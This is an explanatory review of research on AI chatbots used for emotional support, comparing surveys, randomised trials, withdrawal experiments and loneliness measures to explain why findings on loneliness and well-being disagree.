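# Why studies of AI emotional support disagree, and how to reconcile them

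## The studies that disagree and the terms needed to compare them

Many people now use AI chatbots for emotional support. They talk through worries, ask for relationship advice, or look for company when they feel lonely. Studies of whether this leaves people better off have produced findings that are hard to reconcile. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely after a session with a chatbot. But *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reported that two weeks of daily chats with a supportive chatbot lowered students' loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. People who use chatbots for companionship also tend to report lower well-being. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people in romantic relationships with chatbots,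 calls this association robust in its review of earlier research.

All three findings could be correct, because they come from different products, kinds of study and points in time.

### Companions, assistants and therapy chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot product for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Replika or Character.AI. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes companions from assistants because companions respond empathetically rather than neutrally, have no specific task to complete, and are meant to form a long-term bond with the user. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot people use for many tasks, including emotional support. A therapy chatbot, such as Tess, delivers a psychological treatment or exercise. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health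 Care* (2026) reports reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety among university students using Tess.

Companions and assistants are designed for different purposes, but people use them in overlapping ways. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found this overlap when it compared 101 people who used ChatGPT for more than three hours a week with 101 people who used Replika that much. A study of "chatbot users" may therefore mix people who are in love with a Replika character with people who ask ChatGPT how to patch up an argument, and its average may describe neither group well.

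### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Survey estimates for adults range from 4% to more than half, largely because the questions differ. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), and 4% said they used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

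A much larger figure comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey from May 2026. It puts use for companionship purposes at 27% of US adult internet users. To count, a person had to have used an assistant or similar chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

- amusement or entertainment
- sharing thoughts and experiences
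- advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings
- role-playing scenarios they might face
- romantic chat

Someone who asked ChatGPT for a joke and did nothing else on the list would qualify. Entertainment was the most common of the seven listed uses, at 66% of those who qualified, while 32% had discussed their feelings and 20% had used a chatbot when lonely. Elon University's news item *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) applies the words "significant emotional or social" to the 27%, which is stronger than the definition allows.

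The American surveys agree much more closely when their narrower answers are compared. In Elon's group, which made up 27% of internet users, 20% ticked the box for using a chatbot when lonely. That is about 5% of internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. But wording matters even within one questionnaire, since 38% of Elon's group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", nearly twice the share who ticked the box.

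Two similar British figures describe different groups of people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that 33% of 2,028 adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, but only among people who regularly use large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, so it represents a smaller share of all adults.

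Surveys that ask other questions report different rates of use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. In a George Mason University survey of 507 adults, 53.6% said they used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

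Most of this support comes from general-purpose assistants. Among the people in Elon's 27%, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, so about 2% of all internet users had used Character.AI. For Britain, GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports that 5% used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. That probably means less than 2% of all adults, because AISI's chart of products covers only people who reported some companionship use. Companies' own totals look far bigger but are hard to interpret. De Freitas gives Replika 2.5 million users, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites more than 40 million. The smaller figure may count only active users, and the larger one everyone who ever signed up.

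Therapy chatbot users are the hardest to count because surveys usually ask about a purpose, such as mental health, or about a well-known brand. A person who discusses anxiety with ChatGPT is not using a therapy chatbot, so the 24% and 53.6% above are not estimates of how many people use products like Tess.

### What each kind of study can answer

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference. For example, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some French adults to hold a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days while others carried on as usual. Loneliness rose in the group that chatted. Such a trial measures the effect of asking people to do one thing instead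 of another. Participants may not resemble people who seek out a chatbot on their own, and they may not use it as much as the researchers ask.

A study needs a comparison group to show that a chatbot reduced loneliness, because people who join a programme when they are lonely often feel better later anyway. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That drop alone cannot show that the chatbot helped.

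A cross-sectional survey collects data from people at a single point in time. It can show who uses chatbots and whether users are lonelier than non-users, but not why. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who had were lonelier. Gallup's researchers could not determine whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Selection occurs when lonely people are more likely to choose a chatbot, and it can make a harmless or even helpful product look harmful.

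A longitudinal survey questions the same people several times, so researchers can see which change tends to come first. The psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). Loneliness may have led people to chatbots, and chatbot use may in turn have made them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). The order of events is better evidence of cause than a one-time survey, but it isn't proof. Folk told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be causing both, such as a move to a new city, which might make someone lonelier and lead them to use a chatbot more.

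When researchers cannot assign people at random, they can use a quasi-experiment, which relies on an event or a comparison group to approximate random assignment. De Freitas and others compared Reddit posts from before and after two product changes: Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) takes another approach, combining social media data on companion users with interviews. Such designs can estimate how a real event affected real users, but only by assuming that nothing else changed at the same time and that the comparison group would otherwise have followed the same course as the users.

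A withdrawal experiment randomly assigns some existing chatbot users to stop for a while. Researchers can use it to measure what the chatbot is doing for those users, which they cannot do in a trial with newcomers. A service outage is a rough, unplanned version. During one Character.AI outage, AISI found that posts on the product's Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the hourly average, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep. But the people who posted were not a random sample of users, and distress in the first hours without a chatbot does not show whether the same people would be better or worse off after a month without it.

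### Effect sizes, averages and what a null result can hide

Studies measure loneliness on different scales, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a month the chatbot group averages 44 points on a loneliness questionnaire and the comparison group averages 46, with a standard deviation of 10:

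effect size = (44 − 46) / 10 = −0.2

The minus sign means less loneliness. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the chatbot group score below the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. On a shorter questionnaire with a standard deviation of 2, a difference of 0.4 points would give the same −0.2. Papers call this quantity d, g (d corrected for small samples) or SMD (standardised mean difference).

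However, the standard deviation depends on who takes part. If a trial recruits only very lonely people, the standard deviation might be just 5 points, and the same two-point difference would become −0.4. Chance also affects the estimate. With 100 people in each group, an estimate of −0.2 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.48 to +0.08, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Since that range includes zero, researchers would report no statistically significant effect, although the data would also fit a worthwhile benefit.

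A trial estimates an average effect, the mean difference the chatbot makes across everyone in the study. That average can be zero because the chatbot has no effect on anyone, or because it helps some people and harms others. For example, if it lowers loneliness by 2 points for 60% of people and raises it by 3 points for the other 40%, the average effect is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.

Variation in effects beyond what chance would produce is called heterogeneity. It can exist between people in one study or between the average effects of different studies. A moderator is a feature that the size or direction of an effect depends on. If the 60% who gained were the people with few friends, the number of friends would be a moderator. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) suggests age, attachment style (a person's habitual way of relating to those close to them) and patterns of use as possible moderators.

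Heterogeneity between people is hard to detect because no one can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot over the same month. Mixed effects should spread out the scores in the chatbot group, but in the example above, the standard deviation would rise only from 10 to about 10.3 if the chatbot's effect on a person is unrelated to how lonely they would otherwise be. Few trials could detect that increase. Researchers do better to name a likely moderator in advance and compare the groups it defines.

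Asking people directly gives only weak evidence. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) found that 45% of Americans saw no change in their loneliness from chatbots, 10% felt less lonely, 5% felt lonelier, and 40% had never used one. Among users, about three-quarters noticed no difference, 17% felt less lonely, and 8% felt lonelier. If these reports are accurate, both explanations of a null average are partly right, because most people notice no change and smaller groups move in opposite directions. But people are not always good judges of what changed their loneliness.

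### The six parts of a finding

The claim that chatbots reduce loneliness is incomplete, because a result depends on the user, the product, the dose (how much people use it), the comparator (what the other group does instead), the outcome and the time of measurement. The French trial can serve as an example.

| Part | What it specifies | In the trial by Fréget and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who took part | French adults |
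| Product | Which chatbot they used | A generative AI tool of their choice |
| Dose | How much they used it | At least one personal conversation a day |
| Comparator | What the other group did | Carried on as usual |
| Outcome | What the researchers measured | Loneliness, among other things |
| Time | When they measured it | After 28 days |

Two results contradict each other only if they match on all six parts, or if the parts that differ don't change the effect. De Freitas and colleagues found relief straight after a session, while the comparison with a journal showed no advantage after two weeks, so the two results differ at least in time.

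## What the chatbot is compared with

The two results also come from comparing the chatbot with different things, which can be enough to turn a benefit into a null result or a harm. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign people to four activities and measure their loneliness two weeks later on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the loneliest. The chatbot group averages 2.1.

| What the other group did | Its average score | Chatbot score minus this score | What researchers would report |
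|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 2.2 | −0.1 | The chatbot reduces loneliness |
| Wrote in a journal | 2.1 | 0 | The chatbot makes no difference |
| Texted a person | 1.9 | +0.2 | The chatbot leaves people lonelier |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect sizes would be −0.2, 0 and +0.4. All three would be correct, even though they describe the same people using the same chatbot. If everyone started at 2.2, the chatbot users became less lonely, and the −0.2 is a "harm" only relative to the people who texted someone. That loss is an opportunity cost, the value of the better alternative a person gives up.

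*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind (a therapy chatbot), ChatGPT or no intervention. ChatMind lowered depression scores compared with no intervention (d = −0.47), but made no detectable difference compared with ChatGPT (d = 0.03), because the ChatGPT users had improved almost as much. The trial is a weak guide to whether ChatMind works, since only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions and a second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit. But it shows how the choice of comparison can change the conclusion about the same product.

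### Waiting lists and the Therabot trial

In a waiting-list trial, one group gets the treatment now and the other gets it later. The best-known chatbot example is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College that uses cognitive behavioural therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and co-authors, reports on 210 US adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average, they used it for about six hours in total.

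The Mental Elf's independent commentary, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, reports the results. Depression scores range from 0 to 27, and a minus sign means fewer symptoms.

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression: change in the Therabot group | −6.13 points | −7.93 points |
| Depression: change in the waiting group | −2.63 points | −4.22 points |
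| Depression: difference between the groups | −3.50 points | −3.71 points |
| Anxiety: effect size | −0.84 | −0.79 |
| Weight concerns: effect size | −0.82 | −0.63 |

These are large effects by the usual standards, but the waiting-list group improved by more than half as much as the chatbot group, and publicity for the trial left that out. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reported a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, which compares Therabot users with their own earlier scores. Their scores fell by 7.93 points, so a 51% reduction implies a starting score of about 15.5. If the waiting-list group started at a similar level, as random assignment makes likely, its symptoms fell by about 27% without the chatbot.

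A waiting list accounts for recovery over time and for the effect of filling in the same questionnaire repeatedly, because both groups experience those. It cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of everything else that only one group received. Therabot users got daily prompts, hours set aside for thinking about their problems, and the knowledge that they had the new treatment. Staff also read the chatbot's messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a bad response. The research team tried to give both groups equal contact with researchers, but participants knew which group they were in. They also rated their own symptoms, so hope could have changed how they felt, how they answered, or both.

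The Mental Elf also objects that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. This matters less because random assignment should have spread those people across both groups.

The senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. But no group in the trial received that therapy, so the comparison relies on studies of other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for future trials with an active control and with in-person therapy of the same length.

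Being on a waiting list may also make people improve less than they otherwise would. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials of therapy with human support. Therapy's advantage was 0.95 standard deviations over a waiting list and 0.63 over usual care. People in usual care improved by 0.64 standard deviations, while people on waiting lists improved by 0.37. This 0.27 difference between the control groups accounts for most of the 0.32 difference in therapy's advantage, as the therapy groups did about equally well in both kinds of trial.

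Therapy has a smaller advantage over usual care than over a waiting list, as expected, because usual care can include real treatment. More troublingly, being on a waiting list may be worse for people than being in no study at all. They may put off changing anything until their turn comes, or feel let down at having to wait.

Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested directly whether being told to wait affects how much people drink. All 185 participants were problem drinkers and received the same personalised feedback about their drinking. The researchers told half of them that this was the treatment and the other half that treatment would follow in four weeks. A month later, 27.6% of those who thought they had been treated were drinking within safe limits, against 13.6% of those who thought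 they were waiting. However, the researchers had not planned that outcome in advance, and the three they had planned showed no overall difference. The clearest sign of a waiting effect was among people who had already begun to change: those "in treatment" cut down to 14.5 drinks a week and those "waiting" to 21.4. People who answer an advertisement for a mental health chatbot have also begun to do something about a problem, so the same effect is plausible in chatbot trials.

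*Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness*, a review of school programmes, partly supports this. It found that in anxiety programmes for selected pupils, control groups that got nothing did better than those on a waiting list, by 0.37 standard deviations. In programmes for all pupils, the type of control group made no clear difference.

If Therabot's advantage shrank in the same proportion as in the therapy trials, its four-week effect on anxiety would fall from −0.84 to about −0.56, which is still substantial. This is only a rough guide, because those trials tested human therapists and measured depression. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining effect comes from the chatbot's therapy and how much from attention and expectation, because a comparison with a waiting list can't separate them.

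### Journals, strangers and other active comparators

An active comparator gives the comparison group something to do. It can be a near-neutral task, such as the word games that *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared with three weeks of Replika, or a serious alternative to the chatbot. Researchers can answer different questions with each kind, and the Canadian trial of first-year students by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues included both.

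The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. Another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot on the messaging app Discord that the team had instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and act as a supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Everyone completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and again on day 15.

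404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal. Converting these percentages into an effect size requires some assumptions. If the questionnaire ran from 20 to 80, students started at 40 on average, and the standard deviation was 10, scores would have dropped by 3.6 points in the peer group and 0.8 in the chatbot group. This would put the chatbot about 0.28 standard deviations behind the peer and level with the journal.

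The journal controls for the possibility that keeping a daily routine, or putting a feeling into words, might help a little whatever the medium. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that earlier studies without control groups could not rule this out. The chatbot did no better against loneliness than writing one sentence, so there is no sign that its conversation added any benefit there. However, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling.

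But the trial had no group that did nothing. The 2% drop in the chatbot and journal groups might have happened anyway over two more weeks at university, or it might be a small benefit of both activities. The result does not contradict a trial in which a chatbot beats a waiting list, because both would be true if writing a sentence a day also beat waiting.

The peer and chatbot conditions differed in more than whether the partner was human. The pairs had met briefly face to face before they started texting. They lived on the same campus and could become friends, and a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

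Li's explanation for the difference is that users of a chatbot "never have the chance to give something back" (UBC). The conversation logs fit this, since students expressed much less empathy to the chatbot than to a peer, but the trial did not test it. A lack of warmth or effort on the chatbot's side doesn't explain the difference, because people in both groups sent eight to ten messages a day and the researchers' analysis found more empathy in the chatbot's messages than in the students'.

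A university choosing between pairing up new students and giving them a chatbot needs to compare the chatbot with everything a real student offers, including meeting in person and the chance of friendship. A psychologist who wants to know whether people can feel connected to a machine needs a tighter comparison, such as one where participants never meet their partner and don't know whether they are texting a person or a chatbot.

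Other trials have found a smaller difference between chatbots and strangers. When De Freitas and colleagues compared single sessions, an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than YouTube, journaling or a task-focused assistant.

Human-versus-AI comparisons also depend on which partner participants wanted. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random for a five-minute text chat. In the two experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis, participants rated the AI above the human only if they had asked for an AI. Two trials with the same chatbot and the same human listeners could therefore disagree about whether the AI is better if one recruited chatbot enthusiasts and the other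 recruited sceptics.

### What chatting replaces in everyday life

Outside a trial, the comparison is with whatever people would have done instead of chatting with an AI, which might be watching television, lying awake or phoning a sister. The effect on loneliness depends on how often the chatbot replaces each of these activities.

The invented scores from earlier show how. Chatting left people 0.1 points less lonely than waiting and 0.2 points lonelier than texting a person. Suppose that for 30% of users the chatbot takes the place of texting someone, and that the other 70% would have done nothing in particular:

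average effect = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.01

The chatbot's average benefit shrinks as more users give up human contact for it. The benefit disappears when a third of users do so, and above that share the chatbot makes the population lonelier on average. Two countries or age groups could therefore get opposite results from the same app because it displaces different things in each.

Evidence on what chatbots displace is suggestive but weak. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. After accounting for in-person contact, the researchers found no significant direct link between chatbot use and well-being. These results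 are consistent with chatbots reducing well-being mainly by replacing human company.

But selection could produce the same pattern, and the researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which changed first. The link through reduced contact is also small, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use.

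What people would do instead of using a chatbot may change as they get used to chatbots. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. If that carries over to daily life, a chatbot that at first fills time people would have spent alone could later compete with time spent with friends. A two-week trial would capture only the early use.

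### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied displacement by having people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The comparison group took a one-day break, rather than none, to make participants less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

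Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for 14 days than among those who gave it up for one day. The 14-day group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. The two groups did not differ in emotional state or broader well-being at either point.

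The estimates are imprecise, with reported p-values that imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 during the experiment and −0.30 to −0.03 at follow-up. These intervals overlap so much that the apparent growth from 0.10 to 0.16 could easily be chance. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the others after the experiment, so the follow-up result may reflect this continued cutback as well as the lasting effect of the two-week break.

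Dropout is a bigger worry. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, and the response rate was 76% in the 14-day group but 66% in the one-day group. Payment may explain the gap, since people earned an $80 bonus for completing the long break and $5.71 for completing the short one. Uneven dropout can create a false difference between groups if the people who drop out of one group are doing better than those who stay.

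For that bias to account for the whole follow-up result, people missing from the one-day group would need to have been about 0.48 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, assuming that people missing from the 14-day group resembled those who stayed. That seems unlikely. But if people missing from the 14-day group were also lonelier than those who stayed, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in each group would be enough, which is harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results from the end of the two weeks to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, although reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

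Participants also knew what they had given up, and they reported their own loneliness. Some may have felt that two weeks without AI ought to have made them more sociable, and answered accordingly. The lack of any change in emotional state counts somewhat against this, because a general wish to report good news should have raised those scores too. In the 14-day group, 19% of those who completed the two weeks used AI when they shouldn't have, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the effect of a full break.

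The main limitation for emotional support is that participants mostly used ChatGPT for other things. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had started asking family or colleagues for things they would normally ask ChatGPT, such as recipes or ideas for work. If that explains the result, the experiment found a social downside to getting practical help from a machine. We can infer little from it about someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce, and even less about someone in love with a Replika character.

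Evidence on attached users looks very different. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined Reddit posts around 30 occasions when a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI that people used for companionship. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. But these people had not agreed to stop, nobody paid them, and many could not expect their companion back. The list of events also leans towards upsetting ones, because Do and colleagues included changes short of a complete loss only if they had already provoked a documented negative reaction. As with the Character.AI outage, the findings show that a sudden loss can hurt, but not how users would fare after a planned break.

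### Why adding and removing a chatbot can give different answers

If a withdrawal experiment shows that giving up ChatGPT makes people less lonely, it doesn't follow that starting to use it made them lonelier. Adding and removing a chatbot affect different people at different points in their lives.

A trial with newcomers measures the effect of introducing a chatbot to people who aren't used to having one. It is still new to them, they haven't formed habits around it, and their friendships haven't changed. A withdrawal experiment starts with people who chose the chatbot, kept using it and have had time to adapt their lives to it. They may, for example, have stopped asking colleagues for help. In the ChatGPT experiment, people who had held an account for longer gained more from the break, which fits this idea, although long-standing users may differ from recent ones in other ways.

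Removing the chatbot also has effects of its own. A regular coffee drinker who quits may get a headache, but that doesn't show that coffee had made their head feel better than if they had never started. Similarly, distress after losing an AI companion might reflect a benefit that has stopped, a dependence that the companion created, or both. A short break could also make life without AI look better than it is, because two weeks without it might prompt a burst of phone calls to old friends that would fade by the third month.

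A chatbot could help new users a little even if established users also benefit from a break. It might fill spare time at first and later replace time with other people. Only a trial that follows new users for months could show such a shift. These trials are getting harder to run as non-users become scarcer, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues give for studying withdrawal. A comparison group that carries on as usual, like the one in the French trial, may now include many people who already talk to ChatGPT.

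### Which comparator fits which decision

The right comparator is whatever would realistically happen otherwise, and that depends on who is deciding.

| Decision | Comparator that fits | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic considers a chatbot for patients in a long queue for therapy | Waiting, with whatever help patients find for themselves | Heinz and colleagues |
| A developer wants to know if a specialised therapy chatbot adds anything | A general-purpose assistant | Kuta and colleagues |
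| A university wants first-year students to feel less lonely | Pairing students with each other | The Canadian student trial |
| A regular ChatGPT user thinks about taking a break | Carrying on | Zhao and colleagues |
| A company plans to retire a companion | Keeping it, or a gradual and well-announced ending | Do and colleagues, without random assignment |

The first row shows that a waiting list can be a reasonable comparison. The Mental Elf cites a BBC report of waits of more than a year for psychological therapy in parts of England's health service. For those patients, the real alternative to a chatbot is waiting, and a clinic may not care whether the chatbot works through its therapy techniques or through attention and hope. But the clinic should care if patients on the trial's waiting list did badly because they knew they would get a chatbot in eight weeks, since patients in an ordinary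 queue have no such promise.

Knowing that a chatbot does worse than a fellow student is of little use to people with no human alternative, such as a widower who will otherwise spend the evening alone. Dunn points out that the students in the Canadian trial had many chances to meet people, and that a companion might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly adult. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

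There is little evidence on isolated people. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people in and around Tokyo who lived alone and were 82 years old on average. Half had a small talking robot at home for four weeks, and the others went without but could try it later. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, less than half the 7-point difference the researchers had considered meaningful when they planned the trial. Human operators wrote the robot's personal replies, so the trial shows that regular messages from attentive strangers can help when the alternative is nothing, but not whether an AI could write those messages equally well.

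Pooling trials doesn't help much yet. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three loneliness trials with 190 participants in total. The average effect was −0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.57 to 1.23, so the data are consistent with anything from a very large reduction in loneliness to a large increase.

Having no one to talk to is also different from preferring a machine. Many isolated people would choose a human if they could, and in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the AI had no advantage among people who had asked for a human. But those experiments had no group that talked to nobody, so talking to an AI could still be better than talking to no one for people who would prefer a human.

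Whether a human alternative exists also depends on who is asking. The widower has none tonight, but a local council with money to spend on loneliness could pay for either chatbot subscriptions or volunteers who phone once a week. For the council, the comparator is the phone call. It would need a trial among isolated people that compared a chatbot with both a regular human caller and no contact at all, and none of these trials did that.

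## What is measured and when

Two studies with the same comparator can still disagree because they measured different outcomes or measured them at different times. In the French trial of 12,365 adults, people who had daily personal conversations with an AI rated them as pleasant, but Osmonbekov reports that the same people ended the month lonelier than the comparison group. The trial would have looked like a success if the researchers had asked only about the conversations.

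### Six outcomes that can move separately

Studies of emotional support usually measure one or more of these six outcomes:

| Outcome | Example of a measure | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How happy or sad a person feels | Now, or yesterday |
| Loneliness right now | Agreement with "I feel left out" | Now |
| Lasting loneliness | How often a person feels left out | Usually left open |
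| Social contact | Number of dinners eaten alone | The past seven days |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at the thought of losing the chatbot | Usually left open |
| Clinical symptoms | A depression questionnaire | Usually the past two weeks |

One outcome can change without another changing. In the Canadian student trial, the chatbot eased negative mood but not loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness but didn't change emotional state.

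AI use and emotional dependence on AI can be related to loneliness in opposite directions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than others, but that among those users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. A study that measured only use would have missed the link between dependence and loneliness. The survey was cross-sectional, so it can't show which came first.

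Similar words can also describe very different outcomes. The French trial found a rise in "depressive affect", which the analysis plan in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) defined as a single question about how depressed people had felt the day before. The Therabot trial measured symptoms of depression with a clinical questionnaire. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other on depression, since a person can feel more depressed on a given day without becoming clinically depressed.

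### How researchers measure loneliness

Many of these studies use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978) introduced it as a 20-item questionnaire. In a later version, reproduced by the research toolkit SPARQtools, people rate how often they feel left out, feel close to others, or feel that there are people they can turn to. Each answer scores 1 to 4 points, so totals range from 20 to 80.

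Scores on the original scale were fairly stable. When people answered again two months later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. The average could still move even if those positions stayed the same. But the full scale is likely to miss brief relief. People asked how often they feel left out will probably think back over weeks or months, so one pleasant evening is unlikely to change their answer. Some items, such as how often people feel shy or outgoing, come close to measuring personality.

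*A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (2004) cut the questionnaire to three items for use by telephone. People report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, recommends a version with the answers "hardly ever or never", "some of the time" and "often", which gives a total between 3 and 9.

The short scale tracks the long one reasonably well, but the two are not interchangeable. Carnegie Mellon University lists a correlation of 0.82 among adults aged 50 to 67. *Measuring loneliness* (Gosling, Colle and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.68 among 1,742 French midwifery students. In that study, both versions related to depression and anxiety in much the same way, but their cut-off scores agreed poorly on which students were lonely. A study that reports how many people stopped being lonely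 could therefore get a different result with the other version, even with the same participants.

The short scale also has no question about whether people have someone to turn to. It is unclear how a Replika user should answer a question about lacking companionship. If they count Replika as a companion, their score could improve without any change in their relationships with other people.

Some researchers instead ask a single question, such as how lonely someone feels from 0 to 10. This is quick, but one answer has more random error than an average of several, because there are no other answers to offset a misread question or a bad morning. The answer also depends on how people understand the word "lonely", and some may be embarrassed to describe themselves that way. The ONS recommends asking a direct question alongside the three indirect ones.

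### What a 15-minute chat does

De Freitas and colleagues also used the three UCLA items, but reworded them as statements about the present, such as "I feel left out". Participants rated these on a 100-point scale. Their studies and the French trial both report results on "the UCLA scale", but their studies measured how people feel now, while the French trial measured how people usually feel.

The numbers below come from the 2024 working paper by De Freitas and colleagues. In the experiment that compared activities (study 3 in the working paper, study 2 in the 2026 journal article), people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes on one randomly assigned activity.

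| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatted with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatted with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The groups are small because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question. The findings held when they included the people who had failed it.

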